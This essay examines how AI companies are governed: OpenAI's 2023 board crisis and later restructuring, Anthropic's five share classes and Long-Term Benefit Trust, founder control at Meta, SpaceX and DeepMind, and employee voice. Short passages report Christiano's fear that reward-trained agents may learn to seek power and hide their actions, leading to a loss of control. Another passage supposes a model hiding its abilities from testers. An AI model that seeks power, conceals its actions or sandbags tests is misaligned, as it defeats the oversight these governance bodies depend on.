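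A fuller explanation might not have helped, because the directors' evidence had gaps. Sutskever testified that he had repeated Murati's claims about Altman's and Brockman's previous jobs without checking them with anyone else. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He thought the process was "rushed" and the board was "inexperienced". If the directors had published the memo, Altman could have attacked its weakest claims and drawn attention away from the stronger ones.

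The directors may also have needed their own advisers to remove the chief executive, because a company's lawyers normally work with him every day. In December 2023 Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023).

Money gave employees another reason to sign. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the deal. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own shares, though his lawyer told him not to say what they were worth. By May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. Employees would have signed whether they wanted to save the company or only the share sale, so their motives can't be inferred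 from the number of signatures. Money alone also doesn't explain why they wanted Altman in particular, because they could have protected their shares by supporting a new chief executive if they had expected investors to do the same.

Loyalty to Altman was surely one reason people signed the letter, but the letter probably overstates that loyalty. Murati thought he was creating chaos among the executives and still wanted him to stay. Sutskever signed after thinking for a year about how to remove him. Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger* quotes him calling his signature a "Hail Mary" to stop the destruction of the company. Other signatories may have had similar doubts, or may have signed because their colleagues had.

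Microsoft's offer to hire the whole group, including its leaders, probably did most to make the threat to resign credible. People who threaten to resign together usually each need a new job, and none of them wants to be the only one who leaves. The offer addressed both concerns. In his message to staff after his return, Altman wrote that Microsoft's executives "were ready to welcome all of us" if he couldn't get OpenAI back. Without that offer, the directors could have waited a few weeks to see who left. Sutskever testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know about the plan at first.

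The offer also weakened the directors' best argument for holding firm. At a meeting that weekend, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think they applied.

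Toner's answer is understandable, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity may prefer no company to a dangerous one. Suppose a director scores OpenAI's effect on humanity at −20 under Altman with the nonprofit in charge, and at 0 if the company is destroyed. The director should then let the company collapse. But once Microsoft had made its offer, the directors could no longer assume that the work would stop if the company did. If the same people continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them, the director might score the result at −30. These numbers are invented, but anyone who valued the nonprofit's oversight would rank the Microsoft outcome below the existing company.

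### A dispute about trust or about safety

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. But it also found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

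It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that the removal wasn't warranted, which is a stronger claim, because a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. Both had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, so they had an interest in finding it sound. However, the summary supports the old directors on several points that OpenAI could have left out, and Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith.

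Toner agrees that the issue was trust but connects it much more closely to safety. In a 2024 podcast she said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it outright. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. According to the blog post *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, she also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, had given them false information about safety processes several times, and had lied to other directors to get her off the board.

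In a later interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner repeated that the directors' job was to make sure OpenAI did the right thing, and that they could not do it without information they could trust. She was gentler about the ChatGPT launch this time. She said it showed how fast companies make decisions under competitive pressure, and did not accuse Altman of hiding it. She called for companies to disclose how they make decisions, and for independent auditors to check whether they do what they claim.

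Toner's account and WilmerHale's finding can both be true. Nobody has produced evidence that the directors wanted to stop a particular model in November 2023. But a director who receives false reports about safety reviews can't tell whether the next model is safe, even if the current one is. WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety makes sense for describing what prompted the vote, but is less useful for judging whether the board could do its job.

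According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that this was not true. Sutskever's memo describes what seems to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo. But he got the story from Murati, so his memo does not independently confirm her account. He never spoke to the lawyer concerned, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

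Toner seems to have had firmer evidence for another incident. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) repeats the New Yorker's report that in late 2022 Altman told the directors a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. If this account is right, a director caught the error by asking for documents, without secret memos or a vote.

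Shivon Zilis, another former director, also gave some support to Toner's account of the ChatGPT launch. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" because nobody had communicated with it beforehand. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she may have wanted to help his case, but Toner had said much the same two years earlier.

### How Musk's lawsuit ended

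Musk's lawsuit was in part a second attempt to remove Altman, this time through a court. He wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, reverse OpenAI's change into a more conventional company, and order up to $150 billion in damages paid to its nonprofit. On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine unanimously rejected his claims after less than two hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

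The jurors decided that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment, and he did not file until 2024. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that one question remained open: whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when they raised money.

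Because the case was decided on dates, the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission or whether Altman had lied to his directors. The testimony is still useful because the witnesses gave it under oath and faced questions from lawyers on both sides.

### The structure since October 2025

In March 2024, soon after Altman's return, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and added three directors. One of them, Fidji Simo, later became head of OpenAI's applications business, reporting to Altman.

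In late 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted into a more ordinary business, with shares and no cap on profits. The investors still had no vote over the nonprofit's directors, but they could make it expensive for those directors to refuse the conversion.

In October 2025 OpenAI split into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation got 26% of the shares, Microsoft has about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, whatever its share of the stock. A scholar of nonprofit accountability argued in The Conversation that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three quarters of its control, but that confuses ownership with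 control.

The agreement also requires the Group's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its finances, on questions of safety and security. It lets the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore overrule Altman, who normally makes the final decision under the Preparedness Framework.

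At about the same time, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." The Conversation called this change an explicit signal that profit now came before safety.

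The evidence for that reading is mixed. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 used almost the same wording in their announcement, so OpenAI was describing its mission without "safely" well before the restructuring. An AI that harmed people on a large scale would also fail to benefit all of humanity. But The Conversation made a better legal point, that if directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone, it would help for the mission to mention safety. A director who approved a risky release could argue that its benefits outweighed the danger, and a court would find that harder to dispute under the new wording.

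The two boards also overlap, with all but one of the directors serving on both as of February 2026. These directors have to consider the Group's revenue in one role and set it aside in the other to protect the mission. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thought the agreement gave stronger protection than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

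The Foundation itself has a lot to lose. Observer (2026) put the value of its stake at around $130 billion and reported that it planned to spend at least $1 billion that year on causes such as health research. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion on paper, or 13 years of spending at that rate. Directors can't keep this money for themselves, but they might sincerely believe that it would save lives, which could make them more reluctant to halt a release than greed would.

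Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. This separates him from the Group's commercial decisions, but it could also mean he hears about them late, or from people who have already made up their minds.

### Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He also attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear the commercial discussion without taking responsibility for it.

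Christiano explained his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He wrote that AI could soon automate its own research and improve very rapidly. Developers currently train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he feared that this might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies built it without better alignment, and he thought most people could die.

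He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. Taken literally, the figures imply that he expected the risk to rise to about 6% in each of the second and third years. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed that OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and wrote that his decision neither endorsed nor criticized the company's safety practices.

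Christiano's appointment gives the committee someone who can spot a weak technical argument. It also helps OpenAI's reputation, whether or not he changes anything. He seems to have anticipated this, because he asked outsiders to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If OpenAI ignored his advice, he could resign publicly, which would attract a lot of attention after that request.

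### Using the power to halt a release

Outsiders can't easily tell how the committee uses its power. Neither The Conversation's article nor Christiano's statement mentions a release that the committee stopped, but that is weak evidence that it never has. Aprill pointed out that companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. The committee could also have an effect without issuing an order, since an executive who expected a refusal might delay a model before the committee ruled on it. To outsiders, this would look the same as a committee that approved everything. OpenAI could make the committee's influence clearer by publishing how often it asks for changes and whether the company makes them.

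One former OpenAI researcher told the New Yorker that Altman tends to build structures that constrain him "on paper" and later manoeuvre around them. But the committee's power to order a halt is more specific than the old directors' power to dismiss him, and probably easier to use. Few employees would leave for Microsoft because of a six-week delay, and investors would lose some revenue rather than the leader they had backed. The committee can also lift a halt once engineers have fixed the problem, so a mistake would do less damage. The directors in 2023 went straight from private suspicion to dismissal in one vote, without an intermediate step of this kind.

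The committee needs accurate information to know when to order a halt. If an executive tells it that a model has passed a review when it hasn't, the committee has no reason to intervene. Being misled in this way was the old directors' main complaint, and new legal authority doesn't solve it. The committee would need to see test results itself and talk to the testers without their managers present. Toner's request for documents in 2022 is a good model.

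If Altman evaded a halt, the Foundation would have to threaten his job, and it would face the same problem as in 2023. Employees now have more to lose from a crisis because they own shares in a much more valuable company. Investors also have more influence because OpenAI keeps needing money. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, and an investor of that size can refuse OpenAI's next request for money even without a vote on the Foundation's board. But OpenAI has several times as many employees as it had in 2023, which would make it harder for them to agree on a letter in one weekend or for one competitor to hire them all.

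Directors could improve their chances by collecting firsthand evidence, writing an explanation that would convince staff, finding a successor who wanted Altman gone, and asking the largest investor beforehand whether it would support them. Each of these steps means telling more people, any of whom might warn the founder. Sutskever avoided that risk by telling almost nobody, but the directors had to persuade 770 employees after the announcement, while Altman was on the phone to them.

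## Share classes, trusts and parent companies

Sam Altman had no controlling block of votes in 2023, so he needed support from employees and Microsoft to get his job back. Founders who want firmer protection usually get it from dual-class stock. The company sells shares with one vote each to the public and gives its founders supervoting shares, often with ten votes each. According to the law firm Cooley's guide *Considerations for implementing a multi class share structure* (2025), some companies do this because of the "visionary founder" theory that the founder should keep control even after outsiders own most of the company.

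Tallarita (2024) found that most dual-class companies choose similar or identical arrangements, although the law would let them design their own. Anthropic designed its own and told investors that the arrangement had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic separates votes from money more completely than a company with ordinary supervoting shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit describe the five classes:

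| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and employees | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
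| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

Class N keeps two of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power from using their shares to influence the company. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they become Class A shares and gain votes, but those votes still count towards the 49.9%.

The founders need a special share because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that they had split their holdings about evenly. The prospectus lists between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares for each founder, according to Financial Express, though these figures include some options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares he votes for others. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable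 fund. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so each founder has about 1.4% and all seven have about 10%.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they do, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Issuing new shares can't dilute the Class F share. A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or committing misconduct serious enough to count as "cause". But Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say.

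The trust's power grew more slowly. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust would also get advance notice of certain important board decisions. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, noted that its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He still answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

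### Electing a director and removing the chief executive

The founders and public shareholders vote together on the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Suppose four founders, who together own less than 6% of the company, want a candidate, Smith, for one of these seats, and the other three founders oppose her. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so the four win there, and all of the Class F share's votes, 50.1% of the total, go to Smith. Even if every Class A share were voted against her, she would win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

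The result changes if the founders can't reach a majority, for example because one abstains and the other six split evenly. The Class F vote is then divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote, which gives Class A shareholders more influence. If 70% of Class A votes are against Smith, 70% of the Class F vote is too, and she loses.

As founders leave, it takes fewer of them to control the vote. Founder LLC needs four votes for a majority when it has six or seven members, three when it has four or five, and two when it has three. The Class F share survives with three members, so two people could eventually decide every general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

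The trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei as chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out. The trustees would have to ask the four directors they elect, known as Class T directors, to vote for his removal at a board meeting. The Amodei siblings hold two of the other three seats. If the third director sided with them, the motion would need all four Class T votes to pass, four to three. If one of the four refused, it would fail by the same margin. If Amodei had to sit out a vote on his own job, one refusal would produce a tie, and he would remain chief executive.

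The trustees could then remove the director who refused, elect somebody more willing and try again. In principle, they are nearly as powerful as OpenAI's directors were in 2023. But each stage takes time and involves more people who might warn the founders, and thezvi describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the others. Even if the trust succeeded, Founder LLC could keep Amodei on the board, where he would have a say in his own replacement.

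Founders also have a say in who joins the board. Because the trust elects a majority of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and can skip some of the usual requirements. It uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors, so she has no role in setting her brother's salary.

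### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

thezvi claims that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. This is broadly right, but "overrule" suggests that they could reverse one decision and leave the trust in place. What they can do is abolish it. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

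Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who studied dual-class terms, told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". His scenario includes employees because the founders apparently can't win the shareholder vote with their Class F share alone.

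It's less certain that founders and employees could win without outside investors. According to NPR's figures, the founders' stakes total more than $140 billion and the employees' $232 billion. Together, that is a fifth to a quarter of the equity in a company worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Their share of the votes would be larger, since Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares and employees have extra Class E votes. thezvi says employees get those votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so employees who pledged more have more say over whether the trust survives.

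A single founder can block the trust's abolition by refusing to agree to it. The trust is therefore much safer when the founders disagree about a model than when they agree, which makes it a weak check on them when they are united. Anthropic's seven founders have worked together since before the company existed. Even the threat of abolition might make the trustees give way, and the public would then probably never hear about the dispute.

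Some critics worry about the opposite problem, that a mission's guardians may be too hard to remove. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the ice cream company's social goals. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and boycotts followed. Fortune (2026) reported that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the next few months and that seven American states sold pension fund holdings. Jesse Fried, another Harvard law professor, told the magazine that the guardians "could do whatever they wanted" however much it cost Unilever.

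The boycotts can't explain all of that loss, because Unilever also warned investors that summer about rising costs. But Fried's point still applies to Anthropic's trustees, who own no shares and lose nothing if the price falls. Supporters of the trust would reply that this is why the trustees should have the power. Trustees who lost money whenever they delayed a model would have the same incentives as everyone else at the company.

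### When most of the founders have gone

If enough of Anthropic's founders leave that Founder LLC has fewer than three members for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, and the Class F share lapses at the end of it, according to The Business Times. A supermajority of the founders can also give up the share earlier. In either case, the employees' Class E shares end too, and ordinary shareholders gain full control over the three seats that the founders used to decide.

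The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would become the most powerful group at Anthropic. Shareholders who wanted their four seats back would need the support of 85% of all Class A shares. Unvoted shares count toward that total, so the proposal would fail if the owners of 16% of Class A shares didn't vote, even if everyone else supported it. Directors would also serve staggered three-year terms in three groups. Companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one year.

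The founders' share could be a long way from lapsing. Dario Amodei is 43, and the countdown doesn't start while three members remain. Reuters, reporting on the filing, wrote of "co-founders or their successors", so Founder LLC might outlast the founders' careers. thezvi expects the share to lapse well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. The founders' rules are therefore likely to matter more for the most dangerous decisions than the rules for what comes after them.

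### Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold supervoting shares with ten votes each, so their power depends on how much they own. If a founder owns a fraction e of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote a share, the founder's part of the vote is:

10e / (1 + 9e)

Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta, which gives him 62% of the votes by this formula. The Business Times puts the actual figure at about 61%. *The governance of dual class firms* (2026) reports that Musk has about 42% of the economic rights in SpaceX and more than 80% of the votes. The formula gives 88%, which is too high because a few other insiders also have ten-vote shares.

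A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when everyone else's carry one, keeps a majority of the votes until he owns less than one eleventh of the company, or about 9%. Zuckerberg would lose control of Meta if he gave away half of his shares and each share carried one vote for its new owner. Anthropic's founders could give away far more of their shares and still control Anthropic. This makes it easier for them to honour their pledge, but they could one day control a company in which they have almost no money at risk.

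All ten shareholder proposals at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 failed. They could not have passed, because Zuckerberg held 61% of the votes and opposed them. Even if 90% of the other shareholders' votes had supported a proposal on children's safety, the official result would have been only about 35% in favour. Directors would have to subtract Zuckerberg's votes to see what outside investors thought.

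Neither Meta nor SpaceX has a body like Anthropic's trust that picks most of the board independently of the founder. Musk can decide who oversees him at SpaceX and, through SpaceX, who oversees xAI. SpaceX investors who dislike xAI's approach to safety can sell their shares, but they must also give up their stake in its rocket and satellite businesses. That probably weakens the only signal these investors can send, since the share price reflects all of these businesses.

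### DeepMind inside Google

Demis Hassabis has no shares that protect him, because he and his co-founders sold DeepMind. They asked for promises instead, and when Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. In 2019, the journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that the two sides had also signed an agreement to put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the ethics board's control. Google never published the board's membership.

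DeepMind's founders spent years trying to turn these promises into legal independence. Parmy Olson, then at The Wall Street Journal, reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told staff in April 2021. According to Olson, Google planned to have an ethics board, made up mostly of its own senior executives, review DeepMind's work.

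DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. The company earned most of its income from its parent, Alphabet, which had written off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. DeepMind could threaten to leave only if its researchers were willing to walk out, and even then Google would have kept the code, the computers and the name.

The military promise didn't last either. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles to remove a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that presented the new version. He may have changed his mind about national security, as others in the industry did. But a founder who disagreed with his parent company's decision would have had to either resign or help explain it, so co-writing the post is weak evidence of what he thought.

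A rich parent company can help safety because it can afford to delay a release. Google earns most of its money from advertising and can hold back a model for months. Before ChatGPT, it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the public, partly because it feared for its reputation. When ChatGPT became popular, Google felt threatened and hurried to release a rival, even though it still had the money to wait.

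Hassabis also answers to Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin control through their votes. If Hassabis wanted to delay a model and Pichai didn't, Hassabis would have to hope that Page and Brin, who gave up their executive posts in 2019, would take his side.

### How dual-class companies change with age

Dual-class shares used to be unusual. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

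Investors in companies with dual-class shares have done well at first. In Ritter's figures for technology companies, which go back to 1980, those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. The share structure doesn't explain the whole gap, because founders can insist on extra votes when investors are eager to buy, so the most promising companies are the most likely to have them.

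The advantage of dual-class shares seems to fade. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones over many years. The dual-class companies were worth more relative to their assets when they listed, but the premium disappeared within roughly six to nine years. The gap between the controlling shareholders' votes and their economic stake also tended to widen as the companies aged. Founders sell shares to diversify but keep the votes, so they bear less of the financial cost of their mistakes.

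Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 speech. He compared dual-class companies whose special shares expired on a set date with those whose founders could keep them forever. The two groups had similar valuations soon after listing, but seven or more years later, the companies with permanent special shares had considerably lower valuations.

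Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in *Extreme Governance* (2010) that a dual-class company's value tended to rise with the insiders' economic stake and fall with their voting power. Anthropic's founders would have 50.1% of the votes and an economic stake of about 2% after their donations, a wider gap than at most of the companies in such studies. The Business Times reported that Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, called this design "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount on the shares.

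However, these researchers measured what companies were worth to investors. If a founder gave up a large contract because a model was dangerous, the company's value would fall, and the researchers would count that as harm from founder control. The studies are therefore better evidence about whether founders stay competent and attentive than about whether they stay careful. Founders who have stopped noticing what customers want may also have stopped noticing what testers say, but nobody has studied whether this happens.

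Anthropic listed in November 2026, so if it followed the average pattern, the benefits of founder control would run out between 2032 and 2035. Amodei expects AI to become extremely powerful well before then. If he's right, the research on ageing companies gives less reason to worry about Anthropic than about Meta, which listed in 2012 and is still controlled by its founder.

### Whether founder control protects safety

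The argument for letting AI founders keep control has four premises: the founders care about safety, control lets them act on that concern, their values will last, and their successors will share those values. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true when the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 41%. Decisions in the next year or two depend only on the first two premises, and the chance that both are true is 64%. These percentages are invented, but the argument is stronger over a short period than a long one because fewer premises have to be true.

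There is decent evidence that Anthropic's founders care about safety. Amodei gave similar odds of disaster in a private memo and in public. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it had chosen not to develop "certain commercially attractive offerings", such as image and video generators, so that more computing power could go to research and safety. That choice also left more chips for the coding tools responsible for most of its reputation with businesses, so it was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds.

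Anthropic's founders each have more than $20 billion in shares, and would keep over $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged. The pledge reduces their personal reason to want a higher share price, but the causes they support will get more if the price rises, so a founder could hurry a launch for charitable reasons. The NDTV column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* raises a different worry, that seven close colleagues will agree too easily. People who care deeply about safety can still share the same wrong idea of what is safe, and former employees told the columnist that the company's view of existential risk was hard to contradict.

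The premise also doesn't carry over from one company to another. An investor or regulator who accepted founder control at Anthropic because of its founders' views would still have to judge Zuckerberg's and Musk's views separately.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best example of control letting founders act. Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February 2026, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms tied to hostile governments. In August, a California judge called the government's action unlawful retaliation, but in September a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation. If ordinary shareholders had been in control, they might have demanded a compromise long before the September ruling.

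But Anthropic was a private company at the time, and the Class F share didn't yet exist in its present role. The same was true when Anthropic delayed its Mythos model. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the delay was possible because the trust and the founders agreed, but that "this was at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". In his Fortune article, *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), Gadinis argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposed a practical test: whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic hasn't yet missed a revenue target as a public company.

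Voting control lets the founders ignore unhappy investors, but it doesn't release the company from its contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to The Business Times. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. With $132 billion in cash and investments, plus what it raised from the listing, it could easily afford to delay a model for six weeks. A two-year pause would be much harder, because the company would still owe its suppliers, and lenders can negotiate vetoes that shareholders don't have.

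It is harder to judge whether values last, since Anthropic is only five years old. The Stanford researchers found that a founder's ideas about employment could shape a company for years, and all seven of Anthropic's founders are still there. But Facebook kept both its founder and its mission, and still reinterpreted the mission in a profitable way. The NDTV columnist recalled that the company kept its mission of connecting people after it listed in 2012, and used it to justify newsfeed changes that spread divisive posts. The meaning of "safety" could change in the same way, for example if it came to mean staying ahead of less careful rivals.

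Supporters of the last premise can point to The New York Times, where one family has controlled most board seats through special shares for generations and still puts journalism first. But most heirs do worse. A 2006 study by Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit found that companies were worth more when their founders managed them, but lost value when the founders' descendants ran them. The experience that made founders careful is harder to pass on than their shares. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on heirs by giving the trust a permanent majority of the board. Even if someone with no interest in the mission obtained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

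That makes the trustees the most important successors. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for this role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees, so the trustees are more likely to share the founders' values but less likely to be independent of them.

thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members in late 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. All of them know how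 to run or question a large institution, and Narasimhan's industry has decades of experience in testing dangerous products before it sells them. None is known for research on keeping AI under control.

This matters most when the company's own experts disagree. If Anthropic's testers said that a model might be hiding its abilities and its researchers said the test was faulty, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe. They could hire outside specialists, but they would first need to know about the disagreement. The OpenAI Foundation's board has at least two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who could interpret the test results themselves, while Anthropic's trust still has an empty fifth seat.

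## Employees as a check on founders

A founder with most of the votes can ignore his shareholders, but he still needs people who know how to train a model, and few people do. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that experienced AI researchers and engineers were getting packages worth as much as $10 million. Losing one is expensive, and losing a whole team could delay a model by months. Researchers can therefore put pressure on Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk that ordinary shareholders can't.

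Employees' influence over founders lasts only while researchers are hard to replace. If a company's models could do the researchers' work, it could ignore a resignation, even though it would then most need someone to object.

### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave or stay and complain. A complaint carries more weight if the person could leave. But someone who can leave easily may not bother to complain, though loyalty can keep people around long enough to do so.

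Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even as lorries took their customers. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, left first. The managers could ignore the lost revenue because the government covered it. An AI company with plenty of money and thousands of applicants might likewise treat the resignations of worried researchers as a hiring problem.

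Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally. The founders' departure gave other worried researchers somewhere to go, but it also meant that none of the seven was at OpenAI to argue about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

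### Whether people expect to be punished

Researchers who stay may still keep quiet. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes or ask awkward questions without being punished. In a 1999 study she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company, asking, for example, whether the team often held mistakes against people. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing errors and asking for feedback. Observers rated teams that did more of this as better performers.

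In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Edmondson found that the better-led units had higher recorded error rates. She suggested that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about errors, so more errors came to light. Similarly, an AI team might report few problems because it is careful or because its members are afraid to report them.

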